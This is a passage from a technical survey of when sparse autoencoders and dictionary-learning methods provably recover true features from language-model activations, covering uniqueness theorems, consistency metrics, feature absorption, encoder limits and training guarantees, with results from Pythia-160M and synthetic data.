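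Real texts may also violate the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the size of each change to vary continuously, but a switch from English to French may always shift the activations by about the same amount. Changes of a fixed size can produce the same kind of tie as the tasks z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂. Unrelated prompts differ in many ways, so pairing prompts at random, as Joshi and colleagues suggest one could, may produce more varying concepts than the activations have dimensions. The concepts' effects then can't be linearly independent, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that the code has one entry for each varying concept, but in the experiments with language models it had one for each dimension of the activations.

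### What each result requires

The theorems replace independence with different kinds of information:

| Result | Data required | Mixing | Relations among factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lachapelle and colleagues, tasks | Labels for many tasks | Need not be invertible | Almost any dependence |
| Bing and colleagues, interventions | Data grouped by intervention | Linear, invertible | Any causal graph without cycles |
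| Lachapelle and colleagues, mechanisms | Sequences, recorded actions, or both | Smooth, invertible | Independent given the past and the actions |
| Klindt and colleagues, video | Consecutive frames | Nonlinear, invertible | Independent |
| Xu and colleagues, partial observation | Unpaired observations | Linear, or piecewise linear with Gaussian factors | No parametric model in the linear case |
| Li and colleagues, domains | Domain labels | Nonlinear, invertible, sparse | Independent within each domain |
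| Joshi and colleagues, paired texts | Pairs that share some concepts | Linear, invertible for the varying concepts | May be dependent |

"Invertible" here means that different values of the factors give different observations, apart from noise. Without a time dimension, mechanism sparsity becomes more restrictive because it requires the factors to be independent given the action. Bing and colleagues allow the factors to influence each other, but they need linear mixing and interventions that fix variables completely.

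As with structural sparsity, most of these results depend on the true level of sparsity, which is unknown. Lachapelle, Deleu and their co-authors point out that accuracy on held-out data can't be used to choose this level, because a representation that mixes the latent features may predict just as well. The 2021 paper on mechanism sparsity chooses it with unsupervised disentanglement ranking, a score that is higher for settings at which separately trained models learn similar features. Such agreement doesn't show that the features are correct.

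## Checking the conditions in a trained sparse autoencoder

The uniqueness theorems for linear dictionaries assume exactly sparse codes, almost no reconstruction error, a well-conditioned dictionary, features that occur in varied combinations, and the right number of atoms. Researchers can measure some of these conditions in a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE). Others concern the unknown features behind the activations, and the SAE gives only indirect evidence about those.

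Exact sparsity can be only partly checked in a trained SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of each code, so its codes are k-sparse by construction. A standard SAE, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, uses a number of atoms that varies between inputs, and a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number over a batch. But the theorems also require the true codes to have at most k active features. We can't find the right k from reconstruction error, because the error falls whenever k rises.

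### The round-trip argument

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a TopK SAE can satisfy the spark condition as a by-product of good training. Let A be the learned dictionary and E the encoder, which turns an activation into a k-sparse code. The round-trip property holds if decoding a code and encoding the result always returns the same code:

E(Aa) = a for every k-sparse a.

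If two k-sparse codes a and a′ then give the same output, a = E(Aa) = E(Aa′) = a′, so the spark condition holds. Song and colleagues derive the property from two premises:

1. **Zero reconstruction error.** AE(y) = y for every training activation y.
2. **Reachability.** For every k-sparse code a, some training activation y has E(y) = a.

For any code a, there is an activation y with E(y) = a, by the second premise. By the first premise, Aa = AE(y) = y, so E(Aa) = E(y) = a. Neither premise involves the true features. If two SAEs satisfy both premises, and the data cover the supports as Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires, their dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

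No finite data set satisfies reachability, because there are infinitely many k-sparse codes. A more basic obstacle is that an overcomplete SAE with a one-layer encoder can't have the exact round-trip property when k is 2 or more. The encoder computes WAa + b before it selects the k largest entries. For it to return every code that uses atoms 1 and 2, the first entry of this vector must equal a₁ whatever the value of a₂, so the first row of WA must begin with 1 and 0. The same argument for every pair of atoms shows that WA must be the identity matrix. This is impossible, because the rank of WA is at most the dimension of the activations, which is less than the number of atoms in an overcomplete dictionary.

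A realistic dictionary might have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at random and independent strengths of mean 0 and variance 1. Even with the best possible W, interference from the other atoms leaves a considerable error, typically about 0.2, in a single-layer encoder's estimate of each atom's strength. The sparse codes are still unique, because almost every dictionary of that size satisfies the spark condition at k = 40, so a better encoder might find the codes that a single layer misses.

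According to the 2025 version, the training objective directly optimises the theorem's prerequisites. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They ask for an approximate round trip and near-zero error, both of which researchers can measure. They acknowledge that nobody can verify from finite observations that the data contain the codes the theorem needs. On language-model activations, they treat agreement between runs as evidence of approximate consistency, not a guarantee.

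### Comparing two dictionaries

Song and colleagues use a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure agreement between two dictionaries. They pair the atoms one to one so that the average absolute cosine similarity between paired atoms is as high as possible, and that average is the score. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same up to the order, sign and scale of their atoms. Researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the true one, if they generated the data themselves, or compare the dictionaries from two training runs.

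Their small synthetic test had 16 random atoms in eight dimensions, three active atoms per sample and 50,000 samples. The MCC with the true dictionary was about 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. The theorem they cite requires 940,800 codes, far more than the 50,000 used, but Hillar and Sommer's result for random codes requires only four samples on each support, and this data set has about 89 per support. The data therefore determine the dictionary, and the standard SAE's low score must come from its objective or its training.

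By a rough calculation, two unrelated dictionaries of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, because 16 random directions in so few dimensions include one fairly close to almost any given direction. The standard SAE therefore did little better than chance. In 768 dimensions, unrelated random dictionaries with several thousand atoms would score below 0.2, so a score of 0.63 would be much stronger evidence that the SAE had recovered the features.

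Song and colleagues then trained seven kinds of SAE on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms and 500 million tokens of text. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of about 0.80 between runs, which is well above chance and more encouraging than earlier reports of overlaps as low as 30 per cent between seeds. But it is close to a best case, because the researchers chose each architecture's settings to maximise this score.

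Individual pairs of atoms varied widely around the average. For matched pairs that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, the average cosine was 0.51. It rose to 0.84 for pairs active between 54 and 1,200 times, and to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent pairs. Song and colleagues also had a language model write an explanation of each atom and rate the similarity of matched atoms' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. About 8 per cent of all pairs had a cosine below 0.34, and their explanations usually had little in common. A claim about a rare feature should therefore be based on that feature's own score rather than the average.

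### Why a stable dictionary is not enough

MCC compares atoms but doesn't measure how the SAE uses them. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruction error but different codes. Their construction starts with k perpendicular atoms and places all the others in the space these span. Two of the extra atoms lie in the plane of the last two perpendicular ones, at different angles. Any point in that plane is a combination of either pair, so one encoder can use the original pair and another can use the new pair.

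This dictionary is deliberately extreme. With k = 40, all 4,096 atoms would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that typical SAEs have this problem.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello measure the codes directly by matching the atoms of two runs and comparing which ones are active for the same input. The overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. If each run activates 40 atoms and 23 are active in both, the overlap is 23/57, or 0.40. Nelson et al. also report the distance between the matched codes relative to their average length. Their dictionary cosine similarity is the same quantity as the dictionary MCC.

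### The approximate restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property would prevent this kind of ambiguity in the codes, but it is impractical to check in full. The approximate version applies the same inequality to fewer combinations of atoms. If S is the union of the supports of two independently drawn codes, then ‖Az‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every vector z that is zero outside S.

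Let G be the table of inner products between the atoms in S. The condition means that all the eigenvalues λᵢ of G lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello don't compute δ itself. They measure the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ(λᵢ − 1)² = trace(G²)/|S| − 1.

For atoms of length 1, this equals |S| − 1 times the average squared cosine between two different atoms in S. They estimate it by multiplying G by a random vector, which takes little enough compute that the estimate can also serve as a penalty during training. To select atoms, they take the 2k largest entries of a single code before the SAE discards the smaller ones, instead of comparing many pairs of inputs. This tends to select atoms that point in similar directions and are most likely to cause problems.

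With k = 40, S contains 80 atoms. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so R is about 0.10 for random atoms. Measured R was close to this for synthetic data with random atoms, and was 0.18 for an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M.

A low R doesn't guarantee a small enough δ, because R is an average and δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory gives eigenvalues between about 0.46 and 1.75, so δ is about 0.75 even though R is only 0.10. Two identical atoms among the 80 would make one eigenvalue 0 and invalidate the guarantee, but they would raise R by only 0.025. The published values of R are useful for comparing SAEs, but they don't establish that any SAE has the property.

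### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and signs of the atoms, under these main conditions:

- **Conditioning.** Both SAEs have the approximate restricted isometry property with the same δ < 1, for every union of two observed supports.
- **Rich supports.** For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only this atom in common.
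- **Varied codes.** The codes on each support fill a region of positive volume, so they don't all lie in a lower-dimensional space.
- **Small error.** Every reconstruction is within ε of its input, and ε is below a limit that depends on the other conditions.

The proof adapts Hillar and Sommer's intersection argument to allow for error. Among the inputs with a given support in the first SAE, k varied ones also share a support in the second. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs closely, so the two supports must span nearly the same subspace. If two supports in the first SAE share only atom i, the corresponding supports in the second share exactly one atom, which is the partner of atom i.

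The original condition on varied codes was too weak because it didn't ensure that the varied inputs also shared a support in the second SAE. The researchers found this gap while checking the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, and strengthened the condition. The proof that the atoms match and the final error bounds have now been checked in Lean. The step from the new condition to a suitable set of inputs has only a written proof.

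The limit on the error is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Here ζ measures how far the k varied codes are from being linearly dependent. The experiments scaled every input to length 1, which also limits ζ. With k = 40, the limit on ε is at most about 0.007, even if δ is 0 and the codes are as varied as possible. The squared errors measured on Pythia-160M were between 0.148 and 0.179, so a typical error was about 0.4, roughly 60 times the limit. The theorem also needs the limit to hold for every input, not just on average.

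The proof can guarantee only a far smaller ζ, because that value depends on the volume of available codes divided by the number of possible supports, again about 10⁹⁶. So the result explains which properties help, but it doesn't certify any SAE of this size. It also concerns only agreement between runs. According to the paper, an SAE that meets its condition need not recover the true features.

### Better on synthetic data, worse on Pythia

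The experiments tested three changes to the TopK design, added one after another. An ordinary TopK dictionary often contains pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which the theorem rules out. The first variant, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so codes can be negative. The second, the identifiable SAE (iSAE), adds R as a penalty. The third, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-layer encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

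All the dictionaries had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with k = 40. The synthetic data came from a true dictionary of the same size, with atoms that were either random or grouped in clusters. The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. Each cell gives the dictionary similarity between runs, followed by the overlap of active atoms:

| Variant | Random atoms | Clustered atoms | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
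|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.633 / 0.149 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.804 / 0.393 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.843 / 0.497 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.932 / 0.873 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

With random atoms, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly repeatable, and its squared error was 0.001, compared with 0.447 for TopK. But the synthetic codes were negative as often as positive, which puts TopK at a disadvantage. iSAE-ME's error also corresponds to a distance of about 0.03, which is above the theorem's limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to this result.

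On Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME again had the lowest squared error, at 0.148, but its dictionaries and active atoms were slightly less consistent between runs than those of the TopK baseline. Two iSAE-ME runs shared about 22 of their 40 active atoms, compared with 23 for TopK and 31 for AbsTopK. The distance between matched codes was better than for TopK (0.30 compared with 0.49) but worse than for AbsTopK (0.21). Lower reconstruction error therefore didn't make features more stable while the error remained large. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimisation, though they note that the dictionaries may also be too small.

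The evidence on conditioning is mixed as well. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114, but the overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. With clustered synthetic atoms, iSAE-ME had the highest R of the four variants (0.230) and by far the most stable codes.

To test whether the encoder was limiting the overlap, the researchers also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects atoms one at a time. With the AbsTopK dictionaries for random atoms, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good enough and the one-layer encoder was failing to use them. But on Pythia-160M, the algorithm lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. Two similar encoders can produce the same imperfect code, so a match between their codes doesn't show that the sparse code is unique.

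These differences did not appear in tests of usefulness. On Pythia-160M, all four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909 in a test of how well a few SAE features could predict known concepts.

### When one feature appears only with another

The requirement of rich supports fails when a child feature c occurs only together with a parent feature p. For example, every occurrence of the word "snake" is also an occurrence of a word beginning with S. If the parent has strength s and the child strength t, then for any number δ,

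sp + tc = (s − δt)p + t(c + δp).

A dictionary that contains c + δp instead of c therefore reproduces every activation, usually with the same number of active atoms. With non-negative codes, this requires s ≥ δt. Activations that contain only the parent are unaffected. A limit on the number of active atoms therefore can't determine the correct value of δ, however much data there is. If the child sometimes occurred alone, the shifted dictionary would need two atoms to represent it instead of one, so the dictionary with c would be sparser.

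An L1 penalty does select a value of δ, but the wrong one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. When both are present, the parent and child codes are 1 − δ and 1, so the penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1. This analysis doesn't rescale the shifted atom to length 1. With rescaling, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. At δ = 1 the parent atom is inactive whenever the child is present, which is called feature absorption. For example, an atom that seems to detect words beginning with S would not activate on "snake", because the atom for "snake" already includes the parent's direction. Absorption also helps under a TopK limit, since it frees one of the k places.

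Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this problem also arises outside the special case. He studies the best solutions of the L1 objective with non-negative codes and atoms of length 1, and makes no assumption about how the data arose. His condition for two features concerns the values one feature takes while the other is off. If we subtract the feature's mean from these values and divide by the distance from the mean to the minimum, their range must contain −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two atoms. A child is always zero when its parent is off, so its only rescaled value is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active.

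Features are stable at any angle if, for each feature, the others still reach both ends of their range in the data points where it is off. Mutually exclusive categories are stable when their atoms are perpendicular, and at any angle if at least half of the data points belong to none of them.

An SAE's learned codes may satisfy the requirement of rich supports because training has already rewritten the parent and child features that would violate it. Dorrell found that real SAEs met his conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them on data sets further from it. Meeting the conditions shows that the optimisation worked, but the underlying features may still form a hierarchy.

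A strong penalty can also merge the children into their parent. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, compares the cost of representing r active children with separate atoms and with one shared parent atom. The separate atoms cost λr, where λ is the penalty for each active atom. The parent costs λ plus an error of α²r, where α is the size of what distinguishes each child. The parent is cheaper when

λ > α²r/(r − 1).

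For three children with α = 0.5, this happens when λ exceeds 0.375. Zhang tested the predicted ordering in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M by measuring the gap between parent and child atoms. The partial correlation was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, and it was almost as strong on held-out data.

### The number of atoms

Most of the uniqueness theorems assume that the learned dictionary has as many atoms as the true one. Song and colleagues tested dictionaries that were too large and too small on synthetic data with k = 8. With 160 learned atoms for 80 true ones, the MCC was 0.95 with the true dictionary but 0.77 between runs. The comparison with the true dictionary counts only the 80 best matches, while the comparison between runs includes all 160 atoms. If the 80 recovered atoms agreed between runs at about 0.95, the other 80 would average 0.59. With 80 learned atoms for 800 true ones,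 the MCC was 0.75 with the true dictionary and 0.60 between runs.

Language models probably resemble the second case, but some of their features are far more common than others, and an SAE doesn't divide its atoms evenly among them. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues sorted 800 features into ten equal groups, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They trained SAEs with 80 atoms and found that a group's share of the atoms was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group receives about 36 atoms for its 80 features, and the rarest about two. A single dictionary can therefore be nearly large enough for common features and much too small for rare ones, which fits the frequency pattern in Pythia-160M.

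Adding atoms to a dictionary has no natural stopping point. Dorrell shows that as the dictionary widens, the optimal solution divides the data more finely, until each direction from the origin that contains data has its own atom. Choosing the correct size therefore requires knowledge of the features themselves.

### Recovery under extreme sparsity

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the strengths of the true features as well as their directions. They study a simple SAE that has no bias or L1 penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. If the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions give an optimal solution for this SAE, but the strengths it computes can still be wrong.

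In the first example, feature 1 has its own direction and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. The true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is still exact because the opposite features cancel in the activation. In the second example, three features lie 120 degrees apart with strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), and its reconstruction error is half the length of the activation.

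The encoder causes only part of the problem. In the second example, subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparser code (0.4, 0.2, 0) also reproduces it exactly. A better encoder could find that code, but no encoder could determine from the activation alone that the original strengths were higher. The spark condition for k = 3 fails in both examples.

Cui and colleagues prove that the true features are an optimal solution, and that the codes are exact, in the limit where the probability S that a feature is zero approaches 1. The result holds if no two feature directions have a positive inner product and the SAE has at least as many atoms as there are features. If the number of atoms equals the number of features, the solution is also unique, apart from the order of the atoms. In this limit, almost every non-zero activation contains only one feature,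 so no other feature interferes with it. In tests with 200 atoms in 20 dimensions, the average number of true features that activated each learned atom fell as S rose.

A high value of S isn't enough, because the number of features also matters. With 4,096 features and 40 active on average, S is 0.99, yet almost every activation mixes dozens of features. For about 99 per cent of the non-zero activations to contain only one feature, S would have to be roughly 0.999995.

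## Whether gradient descent reaches the identified solution

A uniqueness theorem applies only to exact optima, usually with unlimited data. Training starts from random weights and takes a limited number of small steps on a finite sample. Whether it reaches one of those optima is a question of learnability rather than identifiability. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* that current theory doesn't account for initialisation or explain why some methods converge faster than others. They add that models close to the optimum, with almost the same loss, can still differ qualitatively.

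A good fit is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three SAE designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

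### Four causes of failure

When an SAE misses features that an experimenter built into the data, there are four possible causes. The sample may be so small that a wrong dictionary fits it as well as the true one. The objective's optimum may not be the true dictionary, as when an L1 penalty favours an atom tilted away from the true direction. Training may stop at a poor local optimum, or progress so slowly that it seems to have stopped. The encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes, even for the right dictionary.

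The last problem is the amortisation gap. An SAE trains one encoder and reuses it for every input, which takes much less compute than searching for the best code each time. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

An experimenter who knows the true dictionary can distinguish these causes by scoring it on the training objective. This requires two scores, one with the best possible code for each input and one with the best encoder of the kind the SAE uses. Comparing them with the trained SAE's loss gives four main cases:

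| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The trained SAE has the lower loss on the training data, but the true dictionary has the lower loss on new data | Too little data |
| The trained SAE has the lower loss on new data, even when the true dictionary has the best possible codes | The objective's optimum is not the truth |
| The true dictionary has the lower loss with the best possible codes, but not with the SAE's kind of encoder | The encoder is too simple |
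| The true dictionary has the lower loss even with the SAE's kind of encoder | A poor local optimum or slow training |

A second test starts training from the true dictionary, with an encoder already fitted to it. If the dictionary moves away while the loss falls, the true dictionary is not an optimum for that objective and encoder. If it stays, and its loss is lower than in runs from random starts, those runs failed to reach a better solution. Success in this test shows little about whether training from a random start would recover the dictionary. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) starts one experiment from a slightly noisy copy of the true dictionary. If the noise was applied to each entry separately, the starting atoms already had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the true ones.

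Changing one part of the method at a time also helps show why recovery failed. If another algorithm recovers the features from the same sample, there was enough data. If a new objective improves recovery with the same data and encoder, the old objective was part of the problem. Cui and colleagues found such an improvement when they reweighted the reconstruction loss for features that were not very sparse.

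These tests need artificial data, which may be easier than real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore treat passing the large artificial benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* as a minimum requirement. A design that fails even when the activations are sparse sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model.

### What a one-layer encoder can't compute

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-layer encoder always leaves an amortisation gap when the dictionary is overcomplete and the data include all codes with up to k active features, for k ≥ 2. The gap arises from the same limited rank that rules out an exact round trip from code to data and back. Earlier proofs that such autoencoders converge near the true dictionary are consistent with this result because they concern particular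 distributions of codes.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a related result for features that are either on or off. Suppose the atoms φ₁ and φ₂ have length 1 and inner product c, and the activation x includes Gaussian noise of variance 1. If we knew whether feature 2 was on (z₂ = 1) or off (z₂ = 0), the log-odds that feature 1 is on would be

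φ₁·x − ½ − cz₂ + a constant.

When φ₂·x is very low, feature 2 is almost certainly off, and when it is very high, feature 2 is almost certainly on. In both cases the log-odds that feature 1 is on depend on x only through φ₁·x, but they differ by c between the two cases. A one-layer encoder computes one weighted sum of x for each feature. To be right in either case, the sum for feature 1 would have to be proportional to φ₁·x, so it couldn't reflect the difference of c. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to wet grass, which is weaker evidence for a sprinkler if a wet roof shows that it has rained. Their result covers ReLU SAEs but not TopK SAEs, where the other features also affect whether a feature is active.

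O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher on MCC than a one-layer encoder. When they fixed the true dictionary instead, optimising the code for each input gave the best results. When neither was known, sparse coding, which optimises every code separately, recovered both the codes and the dictionary better than the SAE. But this last test used only 1,024 training samples for 560 possible supports, so too little data may have contributed to the errors.

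A better encoder helps only if the dictionary is roughly right. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on a million artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each. They then kept each learned dictionary and optimised the codes with FISTA, an algorithm that improves a code in repeated steps. The last two columns give the correlation between the true and recovered strengths:

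| SAE and number of atoms | Similarity to true dictionary | Codes from the encoder | Codes from FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU, 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK, 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the smallest setting, the encoder caused most of the error in the codes. In the largest, the TopK dictionary was hardly better than an unrelated one, so no encoder could have helped. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly with the true dictionary, even in combinations absent from the training data, but couldn't make up for errors in an SAE's dictionary. The paper concludes that dictionary learning is the bottleneck.

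The two problems are connected, because training uses the encoder's codes to update the dictionary. Choi and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with FISTA throughout training. They also refitted the strengths without the L1 penalty and discouraged similar atoms from being active together. This method recovered the dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, which shows that a million samples were enough. Because the method changes several things at once, we can't conclude that the encoder was the only problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried dictionary learning with FISTA, but it failed when the number of features became large.

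Rare features cause a further delay. Vafaii and colleagues show that if a feature is active on a fraction ρ of inputs, the average gradient for its atom is proportional to ρ. With plain gradient descent, a feature 1,000 times rarer than another takes about 1,000 times as many steps to correct the same share of its error. They also analyse a simplified version of Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts step sizes automatically, and find that the ratio is still at least about 32. This slow progress can look like convergence because rare features contribute little to the average loss.

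### Hard in general, solvable on suitable data

Sparse dictionary learning is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. However, several algorithms provably succeed on suitable random data.

Spielman, Wang and Wright gave a recovery algorithm for complete dictionaries in 2012. If the columns of Y are the samples and the columns of X are their codes, then Y = AX, where A is the dictionary. When A is invertible, the weighted sums of the rows of Y are the same as those of the rows of X. Each row of X gives one atom's activations over the whole data set. Adding several rows usually fills in zeros, so the sparsest combinations are usually single rows of X. The algorithm finds these rows by linear programming, provided each sample uses no more than about √n of the n atoms. Sun, Qu and Wright later allowed each sample to use a constant fraction of the atoms. Their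 search problem isn't convex, but they proved that it has no spurious local optima when the nonzero activations are random Gaussian values.

Arora, Ge and Moitra gave fast algorithms for learning overcomplete dictionaries when the dictionary has low coherence and the codes are random and sufficiently sparse. Choi and colleagues cite a guarantee by Agarwal and co-authors for a method that alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary, but the method has to start close to the true dictionary. These results show that recovery can be feasible, but they don't cover the usual way of training an SAE.

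### Bias adaptation

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give what they describe as the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. Their method, bias adaptation, replaces the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each unit of the code is active:

1. Train the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, without changing the biases.
2. Every 50 steps, measure how often each unit is active.
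3. Lower the bias of any unit that exceeds its target frequency, and raise the bias of any unit that is almost never active.

A grouped version gives the first group of units a high target, such as 10 per cent, and halves the target for each later group, so that both common and rare features have suitable units.

The guarantee applies to data made of m features with random Gaussian directions and non-negative strengths. If its conditions hold, with high probability every feature soon has a unit that points in almost the same direction. The idea is that, among many random units, one happens to point slightly towards a given feature. A negative bias keeps this unit inactive on most inputs, so the inputs that activate it contain the feature unusually often. Each update then turns the unit further towards the feature.

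Each sample must contain only a few features, and each feature must be strong enough and about as common as the others. The features must also rarely occur together. For any two features, the share of samples containing one that also contain the other must be well below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For 10,000 features, this limit is 1 per cent. A child feature that never appears without its parent fails this condition because its share is 100 per cent. In a test with 256 features, the recovery rate fell sharply as the share approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent.

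The proof covers a simplified algorithm with fixed biases, in which the units' outputs are too small to affect each other. It also requires an SAE with roughly m(1/p)ˢ units, where m is the number of features, p is the target frequency and s is the number of equally strong features per sample. For 384 features, p = 0.01 and s = 3, that is about 400 million units. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, three or fewer units per feature were enough, because the units did affect each other. Once one unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so the other units learn different ones.

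The theorem guarantees that every feature has a corresponding unit, but some units may not correspond to any feature. With 400 million units and 384 features, someone who didn't already know the features would still have to work out which units correspond to one.

### Spurious minima and feature anchoring

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse where SAE training can get stuck. In their simplest example, two perpendicular features of strength 1 appear one at a time, and the SAE has two units, only the more active of which contributes to the output. Suppose unit 1 responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as their average, (½, ½), while unit 2 is never active. The squared error is ½ for each feature. If unit 1 moves its output closer to one feature, it moves away from the other by the same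 amount, so the gradient is zero. Unit 2 has no gradient either, because it never affects the output. Training therefore stays at this solution, even though one unit per feature would give zero error.

Tang and colleagues prove that what they call spurious partial minima are common. These are points with positive error where changing the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the error. One exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among the units in which some unit responds to several features. Changing the encoder and decoder together may still reduce the error, and the theorem doesn't show how often training ends up at such a point.

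One remedy is to reset inactive units towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly. In the example, unit 2 would take over one feature if it responded to that feature more strongly than unit 1 did. Tang and colleagues found that resetting units lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, although a lower loss doesn't prove that the features were better.

They also show that some solutions have zero error without recovering any feature. For example, three atoms, u = (0.71, 0.71), v = (0.71, −0.71) and −v, can reconstruct both perpendicular features exactly. The first feature is 0.71u + 0.71v, and the second is 0.71u + 0.71(−v). This failure comes from the objective, which allows two active atoms when one is enough. Allowing only one active atom would rule out this solution. An L1 penalty would also rule it out, because its codes have an L1 norm of 1.41 instead of 1.

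Their proofs use an approximate loss that treats each feature as if it appeared alone. The approximation is accurate only if each feature is active much less often than once in m inputs, where m is the number of features. In their benchmark, each of 1,000 features is active in about 1 per cent of inputs, so a typical input contains about ten. The bound on the approximation error is then too loose to be useful.

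Their second remedy, feature anchoring, penalises the squared distance between the weights of a few chosen units and directions that the researcher already knows. On the benchmark, anchoring raised the share of the remaining features that the SAE recovered with a cosine above 0.95 from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent for TopK and from 84.8 to 89.4 per cent for BatchTopK. Ordinary ReLU SAEs recovered none of them, with or without anchoring.

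The gain was larger for activations from CLIP, a model that relates images and text. With 30 anchors, the share of matched directions rose from zero to 24 per cent for TopK. But CLIP's true features are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average activation for each image category instead. This average combines everything that images in the category have in common, so matching it doesn't show that the SAE has separated individual features.

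### An experiment with no full recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to tell which cause is responsible. Its data contain 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active with probability 1/32, so a sample contains eight on average, and each active feature has a strength between 1 and 2. In most versions of the data, some features are children that appear only with a particular parent feature.

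Plascencia trained a standard SAE, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, on 262,144 samples. The main protocol used all the samples in each of 200,000 updates. This protocol covered ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, each with 20 random starts. Full recovery meant that every feature had its own atom, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

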